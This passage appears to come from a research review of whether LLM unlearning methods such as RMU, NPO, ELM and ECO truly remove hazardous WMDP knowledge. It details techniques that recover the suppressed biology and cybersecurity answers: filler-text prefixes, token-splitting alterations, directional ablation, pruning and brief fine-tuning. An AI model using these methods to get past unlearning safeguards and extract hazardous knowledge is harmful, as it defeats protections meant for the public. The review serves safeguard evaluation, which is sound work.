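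The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. One trained by preference optimisation replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" to both, although it should have named the second author. ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts) named both authors, although it should not have named the first. ECO does not change the model's weights. It uses a classifier to detect prompts about forgotten material and corrupts their representations, so it has a trigger by design.

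Across many pairs, both methods scored much worse on the retained question than when it appeared alone. Gradient ascent was stable, at least after the single pass through the forget set that Thaker and colleagues gave it, although its overall score was lower to begin with.

ECO also shows that a trigger can be unrelated to hazardous content. The standard test software puts a line naming the subject before every question. Many of the harmless MMLU subjects had "college" in their names and the WMDP subjects didn't, so ECO's classifier learned to separate the two sets by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between two classes. The classifier was trained on the benchmark questions, so there's no reason to expect RMU to pick up the same cue. But inserting only virus names into harmless questions wouldn't reveal a trigger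 like this one.

BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), also combines questions about forgotten and retained material. Ling and colleagues used it to compare each model's answer to the combined prompt with the original model's answer to the harmless question alone. They measured how much of the latter answer reappeared in the former. The original model scored 0.238 and the RMU model scored 0.129, 54% of the original's score.

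That figure probably overstates the trigger's harm. Even on the harmless question alone, RMU's answers had an overlap of only 0.563 with the original model's, which score 1 by definition. Adding the second question reduced both models to slightly under a quarter of their earlier scores, so on this measure the combined prompt hurt RMU about as much as it hurt a model that had unlearned nothing. NPO with a KL loss fell further, from 0.196 to 0.032, or to about a sixth of its earlier score. These ratios are rough because overlap scores don't behave like accuracies, but BLUR is weaker evidence of false alarms in RMU than the tests with a WMDP example.

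### When the prompt contains the answer

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) put the forgotten information back into the prompt and asked unlearned models about it. The models often still couldn't use the information.

Missing knowledge alone would not cause this. A language model can read the time of a meeting from a prompt even if that meeting never appeared in its training data. A model retrained without the forgotten texts should likewise be able to repeat a fact given in its prompt. If an unlearned model can't, unlearning has done more than remove the fact.

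A trigger would easily explain the failure in an RMU model, since a passage about the forgotten subject could set off the disturbance and make the whole passage unusable, including the answer. Preference-based methods might fail for a narrower reason. NPO makes particular texts less probable, so the model may process the passage correctly but still be unlikely to output the answer. Putting a false answer in the prompt could help distinguish these explanations. A model that repeats the false answer but not the true one has probably been trained away from certain words, while one that can repeat neither probably can't use the passage at all. Training may also have damaged the model's general ability to use information in a prompt, which the same test on an unrelated subject would reveal.

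Like other false alarms, this failure doesn't settle whether the forgotten fact is still in the weights. The field extension and green plant examples show that words and context can stop an unlearned model from using what it knows, but that knowledge is harmless, and the model can still produce it when the trigger is absent. Equivalent evidence for virology would be a hazardous question that the model fails in one wording and answers in another.

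## Tests that reword questions about the unlearned material or add text to them

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested unlearning by changing the prompts of biology and cybersecurity tests in 42 ways. It used Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for departing from the original model's output on the retain set.

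Twenty-five of the changes altered the question or put filler text before it. They added unrelated English, Latin or Hindi text, rewrote the question as a conversation or a poem, replaced technical terms with everyday words, or translated everything into one of eleven languages. The other 17 put five answered MMLU questions on an unrelated subject, such as marketing or jurisprudence, before the question. Almost none of these changes add facts about the unlearned material, though a plain-language rewording might explain the term it replaces. A real gain would therefore have to come from knowledge still in the weights.

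The LLMU version of Llama scored 1.0% on the cybersecurity questions and 17.8% on the same questions translated into Farsi, which the paper gives as a rise of 1,750%. Even 17.8% is worse than guessing, so the score must depend on something besides knowledge.

### Answers that aren't a letter

Doshi and Stickland counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't write one of the four letters, so a model can score below 25% by failing to give a letter. Where they trained models themselves, they looked for versions that scored below 20%, which favoured models that often failed to give a letter. A prompt change can raise such a model's score just by getting it to write one.

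Doshi and Stickland also give each model's accuracy on the questions it did answer, and dividing its overall accuracy by this figure gives the share answered. In the last column below, each unanswered question counts for a quarter of a mark, the average for a guess. All figures are for WMDP biology, with the original wording first and the most effective change second.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy with guesses credited |
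|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 30.3% → 31.5% |
| Llama, RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 26.7% → 28.8% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 36.8% → 31.3% |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 26.7% → 43.2% |

RMU's apparent doubling shrinks to a gain of one or two points, and the best of 42 noisy results could easily be that far above the average by luck. The LLMU version of Llama shows a real gain of about 16 points. These figures come from the prompt changes with the highest reported accuracy, so other changes may have recovered more knowledge while producing fewer valid answers.

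The Zephyr LLMU model answered only 27% of the questions in their original wording, but it got 69% of those right, slightly more than the original model's 66.5% on the questions that model answered. Suppression may not have started on the questions the LLMU model answered, or those questions may have been easy.

RMU did worse in a second experiment, in which Doshi and Stickland tried to remove all of biology using Wikipedia articles. They tested the result on ten MMLU subjects, including anatomy and nutrition. Placing five jurisprudence questions before each biology question raised the score of the RMU version of Llama from 13.6% to 37.6%, or from 28.7% to 40.4% with guesses credited. Worked examples might help any model a little, and there are no scores for the original model with the same examples. But a gain of nearly 12 points suggests that the model retained some of the biology.

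In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) addressed the format problem by scoring the written answers and, separately, using the standard WMDP scoring by highest logit, which doesn't depend on format.

The RMU version of Zephyr gave a valid letter on only 37% of the unaltered WMDP biology questions. The letter it rated most likely was right on 39% of those questions and on 25% of the rest, which is chance. Its 30% average therefore combines questions where it seems to use some of its knowledge with questions where it seems to use none. This split would occur if some questions triggered suppression weakly or not at all, but also if the options in some questions gave the answer away.

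### What filler text does to ELM

These are Jang and colleagues' results for the ELM and RMU versions of Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology, scored by the top letter:

| Change to the prompt | ELM | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| English filler text first | 39.8% | 32.3% |
| Latin filler text first | 40.0% | 33.4% |
| Hindi filler text first | 57.1% | 30.7% |
| Rewritten as a conversation | 31.0% | 28.9% |
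| Rewritten as a poem | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Some terms replaced with variables | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Technical terms removed | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| Translated (ten languages) | 28.8–32.8% | 27.4–30.6% |

With Hindi filler, the written answers of the ELM version of Zephyr scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model, so the filler recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Adding the filler also raised accuracy from 28.9% to 47.2% for the ELM version of Mistral-7B and from 34.5% to 59.2% for that of Llama-3-8B. Better answer formatting can't explain the improvement, because the Zephyr version already gave a valid letter about 90% of the time, and its accuracy rose just as much when scored by its most probable answer letter.

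The filler contains no biology and the question after it is unchanged, so the knowledge needed for many of these answers must still be in ELM's weights. Jang and colleagues found supporting evidence using probes, which recovered more correct answers from ELM's activations when the filler came first. The probes recovered almost nothing from RMU's activations, with or without the filler.

Filler leaves every hazardous word in the question, so those words can't be enough by themselves to trigger ELM's suppression. ELM seems to respond to the wider context, perhaps to whether the whole prompt resembles the English scientific prose in its forget set. Jang and colleagues suggest that how Hindi splits into tokens may matter, but they didn't test this.

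Translating the whole question into Hindi left ELM at 29.3%. This might mean that the suppression also works in Hindi, but it could equally mean that a small model struggles with technical questions in Hindi even without unlearning.

Removing technical terms is the most direct test of a word-based trigger, and Jang and colleagues found that it had no effect for either method. However, they removed the terms only from the question, and a single pathogen's name in the answer options might be enough to trigger suppression in RMU. Doshi and Stickland also tried removing the terms from both the question and the options. For the RMU version of Llama on cybersecurity, this raised accuracy more than any of their other changes, from 6.0% to 16.4%, but the score stayed at about 26% when guesses were credited. Removing the terms can also make a question too vague to answer, so a low score is hard to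 interpret.

Jang and colleagues went on to test eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides ELM, RMU and RMU with LAT, these were:

- GradDiff, which adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent.
- RR and RepNoise, which change activations on harmful text.
- TAR, which trains a model to resist later fine-tuning.
- PB&J, which is based on projections.

The third column gives the best score from ten prompt changes, and the last column gives the score with the prompts unchanged on tinyMMLU, a 100-question sample of MMLU.

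| Method | WMDP biology, unaltered | Best of ten changes | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| RR | 32.4% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| RMU with LAT | 30.0% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| GradDiff | 27.4% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
| RepNoise | 25.3% | 26.8% | 37.2% |

Only ELM shows a large recovery. The low tinyMMLU scores at the bottom of the table suggest that some of the other models resist rewording partly because they have become worse at answering questions in general. Jang and colleagues say RMU and TAR show more robust removal of knowledge, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that these ten changes didn't extract the knowledge.

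### A harmless question before the hazardous one

Ling and colleagues reversed their false-alarm test by putting a harmless MMLU question before a WMDP question and scoring the WMDP answer. The RMU version of Zephyr scored 27.7% in biology with the harmless question and 27.3% without it. In cybersecurity it scored 27.7% with the question and 26.7% without it. The original model scored 62.3% in biology with the extra question, so the longer prompt didn't make the task much harder.

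The RMU result alone could mean that the knowledge is either gone or suppressed. But RMU had lost 27 points on MMLU when the WMDP example came first. The order matters because, as the "virulence" example suggests, harmless text before a trigger does not stop the disturbance after it.

ELM's response to filler shows that this doesn't hold for every method.

### Changing the tokens that trigger suppression

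Like Jang and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues had little success with ordinary rewording. Paraphrasing questions to avoid keywords and translating them into less common languages did not make the RMU version of Zephyr noticeably more responsive.

They then inserted stray characters into the text at regular intervals, using 13 kinds of insertion and six spacings. RMU changes only early layers, which deal mostly with surface features such as spelling, so unusual spellings might prevent it from recognising a hazardous word. The model seemed to discuss hazardous subjects more readily, but its WMDP score hardly changed.

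Aimed changes worked far better. Łucki and colleagues used the model's activations to find the tokens affected by the suppression, and altered the text at those places so that the words split into different tokens. RMU's biology score rose sharply. On the same altered prompts, it came within 2.2 points of the original model, compared with a gap of 34.5 points on ordinary prompts. (The alterations may make the questions harder for both models, so this doesn't mean that RMU recovered the full 64.4% the original scored on unaltered questions.)

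The changes can't have supplied the answers, because Łucki and colleagues chose them by looking for signs of suppression, not by checking which ones produced a correct letter. RMU's weights must still contain most of what the original model uses to answer these questions. Prefixes the researchers found by automated search also raised RMU's score, though by less.

The recovery was less complete for written text. Łucki and colleagues measured the RMU model's perplexity on the original model's continuations of WMDP questions. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns text a lower probability. On ordinary prompts it was about 2,370, roughly 1,600 times the original model's. The best set of altered prompts reduced it to 22, still about 16 times the original's. Some of the disturbance may remain under the altered prompts, or their odd spellings may make normal text less likely to follow.

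Łucki and colleagues designed the altered prompts against RMU, but the prompts also raised the scores of models trained with NPO or refusal training. They raised the score of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, by up to 29%. The models may therefore be responding to some of the same tokens, but nobody has mapped the triggers in each one to check.

Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, split the same text into tokens in different ways. They studied methods that alter or remove single facts by changing a small, selected part of the weights. On average, 38.6% of the alternative splits brought back the earlier answer. This average needs a baseline, because unusual splits can confuse any model. In one example with a fact-editing method, 70.1% of the alternative splits produced the old answer before the edit and 43.8% did afterwards, so more than half of the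 splits that had produced the old answer still did.

This is good evidence that a change to the weights can depend on how a text splits into tokens. It doesn't carry over directly to RMU, NPO or ELM, which are fine-tuning methods. Baser and colleagues left such methods out of their main comparison and found that fine-tuning suppresses answers under alternative splits more effectively. Łucki and colleagues had also made every character of the prompt a separate token, which had little effect on RMU's score.

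### Changing the language, script or sentence form

A model may do badly on translated WMDP questions because it is bad at the new language. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this problem by comparing each unlearned model, in the same language, with one trained without the forgotten facts. They taught small models facts, including details about TOFU's invented authors, and then used RMU, SimNPO or GradDiff to make the models unlearn some of them. Their test covers 174 combinations of language and script and 25 kinds of rewording.

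The removal score measures how far unlearning lowers the average probability that a model gives the correct answer. A score of 100% means the probability fell to that of a model that never had the facts, and 0% means it did not change. When the question and answer were in the language used for unlearning, RMU scored 100.2%. Its score fell to 91.1% when only the language of the question changed, and to 63.5% when both changed. When both changed, SimNPO's score fell from 97.2% to 81.8%, but GradDiff's rose from 99.7% to 110.5%, which means the correct answer became less likely than in a model that had never learned it. This could be active suppression of the answer or general damage to the model.

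A change of script could matter even more than a change of language. In one example, Skow and colleagues trained a model to unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. They then tested a question in both scripts, with the answer always in Hindi script. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but the model could still produce the answer when the question was in Hindi script, where the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

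Rewording a question in the same language also made a difference. Changes to modal verbs, such as "can" and "could", left the correct answer most accessible in all three model families. Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular forms of a question more than its meaning. The script example supports this, but a new script also changes nearly every token, so a trigger based on particular tokens would explain it just as well. The result also may not fully apply to WMDP, since a fact learned recently from a few invented biographies could be easier to tie to one wording than virology learned from many papers.

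### Why a failed rewording doesn't show removal

The results differ so much because a prompt change can work only if it alters what a particular method's detector responds to and leaves the question answerable. ELM's detector seems to respond to context, which filler text changes. RMU's responds to words and pieces of words, so a poem about the same pathogen is likely to contain another trigger. In most of these tests, researchers changed the prompt without first finding out what the model was detecting.

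If paraphrased questions fail to recover unlearned material, that is weak evidence that the model has lost it. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged, so all the knowledge is still there, and a gate determines when to redirect the model's activations. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, paraphrased questions gave the same results as the original ones and recovered none of the knowledge.

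Other detectors fail on different changes. *ICCU* (2026) compares two systems that detect requests for forgotten material and refuse them. Both handled paraphrases well, but they differed on questions in other languages. The first system, a classifier, did much worse on these, while the second, whose detector uses a multilingual model, remained stable.

A method that trains a model to recognise a subject in any wording should do well on all of these tests without removing any knowledge. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) tests its method on WMDP questions translated into Spanish and Russian, and attributes the method's resistance to the model still recognising the subject. If that explanation is right, the result is evidence that the method made the model better at detecting the subject.

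In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), the models almost never gave the forgotten answers, even to TOFU's official paraphrases of the questions. The paper appropriately concludes only that the forgetting doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question.

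## Tests that undo the suppression inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can ask a question in its normal wording, let the suppression start, cancel it in the activations or the weights, and see whether the right answers return. Unlike rewording the question, this doesn't require getting past the model's detector.

The strongest version of this test deletes the same component from every token's activation in every question, which adds almost no information. Unlike further training on virology papers, this deletion can't supply the answers, because it is the same whether the right answer is B or D.

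### Deleting one direction

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation a that lies along a unit vector u, so a becomes a − (a·u)u. In the earlier two-dimensional example, u was (0.6, 0.8) and a forget token had the activation (1, 2). If RMU adds (6, 8), the activation becomes (7, 10).

1. The component of (7, 10) along u is 7 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 12.2.
2. Subtracting 12.2·u, which is (7.32, 9.76), leaves (−0.32, 0.24).
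3. The undisturbed (1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along u. Subtracting (1.32, 1.76) from it also leaves (−0.32, 0.24).

This removes the disturbance and leaves everything outside that one direction unchanged. It also removes the token's own component along u, which was 2.2. That is half the information in a two-dimensional example, but only one dimension of the 4,096 in Zephyr-7B's activations.

This works only if RMU adds its vector to the original activation. If RMU had replaced the activation with (6, 8), ablation would leave (0, 0) for every token, and the later layers would have no information to use. RMU's forget loss favors replacement, since it reaches zero only when every forget token's activation equals c·u. A successful recovery therefore shows that training stopped with the forget loss still well above zero.

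Researchers can estimate u by running hazardous prompts through the original and unlearned models, averaging each model's activations, and subtracting one average from the other.

An early experiment on Zephyr-7B used the last token of each prompt to estimate one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then deleted both throughout the RMU model. Activation lengths returned almost to normal, and the model wrote coherent text again. The edit recovered about 71% of the accuracy RMU had removed on WMDP biology and about 45% on cybersecurity.

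Coherent text was not always correct. When prompted for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model repeated the word "The" between blank lines. After the ablation, the RMU model stated fluently that no such mutation was known.

The researchers divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, which ablation undoes, and a deep part, which remains afterwards. RMU changes what the MLP neurons in its three layers write to the residual stream, but not what makes them fire. The researchers suggested that the deep part remains because a neuron that used to write something useful when it fired on virology text may now write the disturbance instead. Deleting the disturbance wouldn't bring back the useful output. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

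### One direction per layer

Łucki and colleagues repeated the ablation with a separate direction for each layer. They also discarded tokens with extreme activations, such as the marker that opens a text, because a few of these can distort an average. The RMU model then scored 64.7% on WMDP biology, compared with 54.2% when they used a single direction and 64.4% for the original model. Its MMLU score hardly changed. On cybersecurity it scored 41.6%, compared with 27.7% before the ablation and 42.6% for the original model.

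Most of the "deep" part seems to have been a limitation of the first edit. If the repurposed neurons had held knowledge that the WMDP questions need, and nothing else in the model duplicated it, no deletion could have restored the full score. Ablating only layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers RMU changed, restored the full score, while ablating layer 7 alone gave 56.7%. The disturbance probably has a somewhat different direction in each of the three layers, so removing a single direction misses some of it.

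There are two reasons not to dismiss the deep part entirely. First, a model could pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test after losing the detail it would need to explain the answer, and nobody has checked the per-layer version's written answers as closely as its multiple-choice answers. Second, the full recovery used the original model to find the directions. When Łucki and colleagues used only the RMU model, contrasting its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text, the best score was 54.6%. But the MMLU score also fell by more than three points in that test, which suggests that the contrast picked up useful information about the subject along with the disturbance. I think the lower score reflects a worse estimate of the directions rather than missing knowledge.

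One of RMU's developers replied to the single-direction experiment that their paper had mostly considered attackers who reach a model through a company's API. Such attackers may be able to fine-tune the model, but the company can apply unlearning afterwards, and the attackers have no access to the activations. This is a fair defence of RMU as a safeguard for a hosted model, but it doesn't help anyone who releases the weights, and it doesn't change the finding that the knowledge is still in the model. The developer also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning at all, or as a robust form of refusal.

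### Why probes found nothing

The full recovery is consistent with the probes and the logit lens finding almost no correct answers at any layer of an RMU model, because RMU disturbs the model before it has computed the answer. The disturbance enters at layers 5 to 7, while the original Zephyr-7B's answers become readable only around layer 19. The disturbance so dominates the input to the later layers that they never compute the answer.

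Outside the disturbed direction, the activation still holds information about the question, the (−0.32, 0.24) of the example, but not the answer. If the answer were there, a probe should find it, because a probe can learn to ignore a direction that is the same for every question. The later layers still have the weights to turn this information into an answer, but they do so only after someone deletes the disturbance.

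### Pruning and a little fine-tuning

Łucki and colleagues also tried removing weights. They scored how much each weight mattered on the WMDP forget set and on MMLU, then set to zero those that mattered only on the forget set (0.9% of the weights for RMU). In an ordinary model this should destroy hazardous knowledge. In the unlearned models it raised the WMDP score, presumably because the weights with the most influence on hazardous text were the ones suppressing that knowledge.

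Fine-tuning is a less clear test because it can teach the model new information. Łucki and colleagues limited this by using very few texts from the retain set. The results below are for WMDP biology, on which the original model scores 64.4%. The refusal-trained model learned to decline questions on the same subject.

| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
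| Ablation, one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The paper calls the ten samples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge, which is slightly too strong because the retain set here consists of harmless biology. Still, ten samples of general biology can't contain the answers to several hundred specialised questions. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered fully. Some of that recovery could be new learning, though it would be surprising if harmless biology alone taught a model enough to raise its WMDP score by 35 points.

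### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a version of this test that allows much more training. They define removal strictly. For a question such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, unlearning has removed the answer only if the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from chance, in a world where the answer was 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable gives no information about the other.

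Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it by training:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of them, 628 facts, as multiple-choice questions.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Practice on Juan Carlos would not help with Pac-Man if the model had lost the facts. But if the model had only learned to withhold dates, the practice could undo that habit for both.

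They applied this to Llama 3 8B with RMU, with gradient ascent plus training on a retain set, and with a method that trains the model on wrong answers. On historical dates, MMLU subjects and a filtered set of 785 WMDP questions, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing already scores 25%. If the original scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or 83% of the original's lead over guessing. The recovery is large by either measure, and it often still happened when they dropped the retain loss to let unlearning do more damage.

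Results differed for random birthdays, invented facts that Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning and retraining, RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so little or nothing came back with those two methods. The facts had seemed to return with an earlier version of the dataset, which contained duplicate names. Roger explains the correction in a post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*. Based on the new result, he warns that benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach the model facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is on knowledge from the original training.

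A commenter on the post offered another explanation. Random birthdays are unrelated, so the model may store each one separately, and retraining on some could fail to recover the rest even if the model still contained them. Roger answered that the exact years of historical events seem about as unrelated to each other, yet retraining recovered those. The reply is reasonable but doesn't rule the explanation out. Deeb and Roger note that their test would miss facts that are each hidden in a different place in the model.

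Another objection was that the test might be too strict, because perfectly removing Harry Potter from a model could leave a gap that matches the missing knowledge, which a little training would fill. Roger replied that an attacker could do the same training. The objection also fails under the paper's definition, because if the gap determines the missing facts, the weights still depend on them.

### Neurons that push against the answer

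Retraining shows that knowledge can return but doesn't identify what had suppressed it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each neuron's role by multiplying its value by the rate at which the right answer's probability changes with that value. A neuron with a value of 2 that raises the probability by 0.05 per unit contributes +0.10. Unlearning could reduce this contribution to zero, or it could leave it unchanged and make another neuron contribute −0.10. The output would be about the same in both cases.

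Yang and colleagues studied the unlearning of facts about celebrities in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using gradient ascent (with and without a retain loss), DPO, NPO and RMU. For most of these methods, neurons' negative contributions to the answer grew by more than their positive ones shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". With gradient ascent and a retain loss, these neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens a token draws on. This mechanism differs from RMU's large vector, but it also leaves the neurons that support the answer in place.

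These contributions estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes, so they can't prove that a neuron stores a fact. Yang and colleagues got a more convincing result when they used the logit lens on the same model to choose between the right answer and a random wrong one. In layers 18 to 27, the lens was right only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like a WMDP score far below 25%, this suggests that the model still has information about which answers are right.

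Chance could explain some of the paper's retraining results. The researchers selected questions the unlearned model got wrong, retrained it on a tenth of them, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to 68% for gradient ascent, 53% for RMU and 18% for NPO. But each question has three options, so a model that had forgotten everything and changed its guesses would get about 33%. Gradient ascent and RMU scored above that, and NPO scored below it. The same problem affects the test with 1,000 harmless instructions. The paper describes recovery in most models, but no Llama model scored above 33.3% afterwards.

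### Does NPO remove some of the knowledge?

NPO resisted almost every intervention better than RMU did. Directional ablation raised its score only to 45.1%, less than halfway back to the original. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign of "deep unlearning", but NPO may instead suppress the knowledge in a way that a few directions don't capture.

The refusal-trained model helps to decide between them. Few people would argue that refusal training removes knowledge, and the logit lens could still read many correct answers from that model's middle layers. Yet ablation raised its WMDP score to only 50.7%, nearly 14 points below the original. Ablation can evidently leave a gap that large when the knowledge is still there, and the NPO model's score after ablation was less than six points lower than the refusal-trained model's. Ablation also cut the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so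 it damaged the model while recovering answers. Fine-tuning did less damage and recovered more, reaching the original WMDP score with 1,000 samples.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, provide some evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge rather than suppress it. They blended unlearned models with models retrained without the forgotten data, averaging their weights in varying proportions. If performance changes smoothly across the blends, the two models probably work in similar ways. Only NPO models blended smoothly with the retrained ones. But this test used TOFU, and Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest that facts like TOFU's are easier to remove. In a separate test on WMDP cybersecurity, Cheng and Amiri found that fine-tuning an NPO model on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid its forgetting.

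Cheng and Amiri also blended the weights of original models with those of their unlearned versions and tested the blends on a benchmark of news and books. As the share of the unlearned model rose, the blends first stopped reproducing passages word for word and only later failed questions about the content. Cheng and Amiri summarise this as "Suppress First, Unlearn Later". However, they observed this order along a line between two sets of weights, and training need not follow that line. Both measurements also rely only on the model's output, so the "unlearn" stage could be a stronger suppression that covers questions as well as quotations.

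I think the NPO models still have most of the hazardous knowledge, though they may have lost some of it. The evidence is weaker than for RMU because the only full recovery used 1,000 training samples.

### Methods that redirect the model to "I don't know"

LUNAR, a newer method, trains only one matrix in one MLP, so that activations on forget texts move to a region where the model replies that it doesn't know. Its developers reported that it resisted several attacks on the model's internals.

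A later test used Llama-2-7B and invented legal contracts. LUNAR's change to the matrix was close to rank one, so it adds varying amounts of nearly the same vector whatever the input. Deleting that vector raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from about 5% to 100%. Computing the vector from the weight change requires the original weights, but the tester also estimated it without them by comparing average activations on prompts the model refused and prompts it answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had changed, and the estimated vector had a cosine similarity of 0.988 to the true one. Deleting the estimated vector at half strength recovered 45% of the answers, while stronger deletions produced garbled text.

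In the same test, the tester sampled 16 answers to each question, and the correct one appeared at least once for about 30% of the questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers resembling the correct ones then raised single-answer accuracy to 60%. The reward gave the model information about the answers, so this is weaker evidence than the deletion. But most of the weight changes were in layers before the LUNAR layer, so the model may have learned to bypass it.

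Adding a vector to an unlearned model's activations can also recover forgotten information. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) built such a vector using authors in the retain set, so that it contained none of the forgotten facts, and adding it brought back much of the forgotten information. The paper chose the most effective strength for the vector, so its result is a worst case for the defender.

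These edits work with so few directions because unlearning tends to change the directions along which activations already vary most. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measured this for gradient ascent and found that the minor directions barely changed. Further training on forgotten material often reversed more than 90% of the change in the main ones. But the direction involved usually isn't a refusal direction. Across six kinds of unlearned model, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* could extract a clean refusal direction from only one, a variant of RMU. Deleting that direction cut refusals from 98% to 0%.

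### Where the knowledge resides

RMU changed three layers of Zephyr-7B, and deleting the disturbance in those layers restored the whole biology score. It is therefore fairly clear that most of what the model needs for these questions is in weights RMU never changed. Whatever the three layers contributed before either survived or wasn't needed. LUNAR's case is similar, with an even smaller change.

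Deeb and Roger produced the same arrangement on purpose. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts stayed in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other unlearned birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

NPO's training isn't confined to a few layers, so it gives no such clue. When Łucki and colleagues ablated one layer at a time, the best result was about 38%, at layer 15. They conclude that every layer can detect dangerous input to some extent. If so, the suppression is spread through the model, and finding it doesn't reveal which weights hold the facts. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues examine the weights directly. They translate vectors in the weights into words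 from the vocabulary, look for vectors that encode a particular concept, and track how unlearning changes them. This avoids the problem that made the probes fail, because a disturbance in the activations can't hide what is stored in the weights.

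## Comparison with models whose knowledge or trigger is known

Researchers have run most of these tests on unlearned models, where nobody knows the right result in advance. A better way to judge a test is to try it on a model that is known to have both the knowledge and a trigger that suppresses it, and on a model that never learned the material. If the test raises the WMDP scores of both models, a higher score doesn't show that knowledge has come back.

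### Detectors outside the model

The simplest way to get a model with a known trigger is to leave its weights unchanged and put a detector in front of it. ECO, whose classifier Thaker and colleagues found to rely on the word "college", works this way. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model to estimate the probability that a prompt concerns the forgotten material. If the probability is above a threshold, ECO adds noise to the first number in each token's initial vector, and the main model answers the corrupted prompt. Otherwise, the main model receives the prompt unchanged.

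Liu and colleagues set the noise level by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value, checking which brings the model's behaviour closer to a target, and moving in that direction. For multiple-choice questions, the target can be the accuracy of random guessing. They tuned the level on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4, then used the same level for every other model.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (gated redirection) intervenes a little later. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters compares the prompt with clusters of forget texts. If the prompt is close enough to a cluster, the method subtracts a direction associated with that cluster from the activations at one layer, then rescales each activation to its original length.

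These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 43.1% | 48.3% | 58.9% |
| RMU | 29.7% | 28.1% | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| ECO | 24.7% | 24.4% | 26.5% | 58.9% |
| Gated redirection | – | 26.5% | – | 58.1% |

ECO looks more thorough than RMU on these scores. It also works on much larger models. With ECO, the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2-Chat fell from 76.5% to 23.2% in biology and kept its MMLU score of 74.7%. But neither ECO nor gated redirection removes any knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can get the original model back by running it without the detector. A detector alone can therefore produce a WMDP score near 25% and an unchanged MMLU score, which are the usual evidence that unlearning has worked.

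A stricter output test doesn't help much. TOFU's "forget quality" compares the unlearned model's answers with those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. A high p-value means a statistical test detects no difference between them. One variant of ECO had a p-value close to 1 in every setting Liu and colleagues tried.

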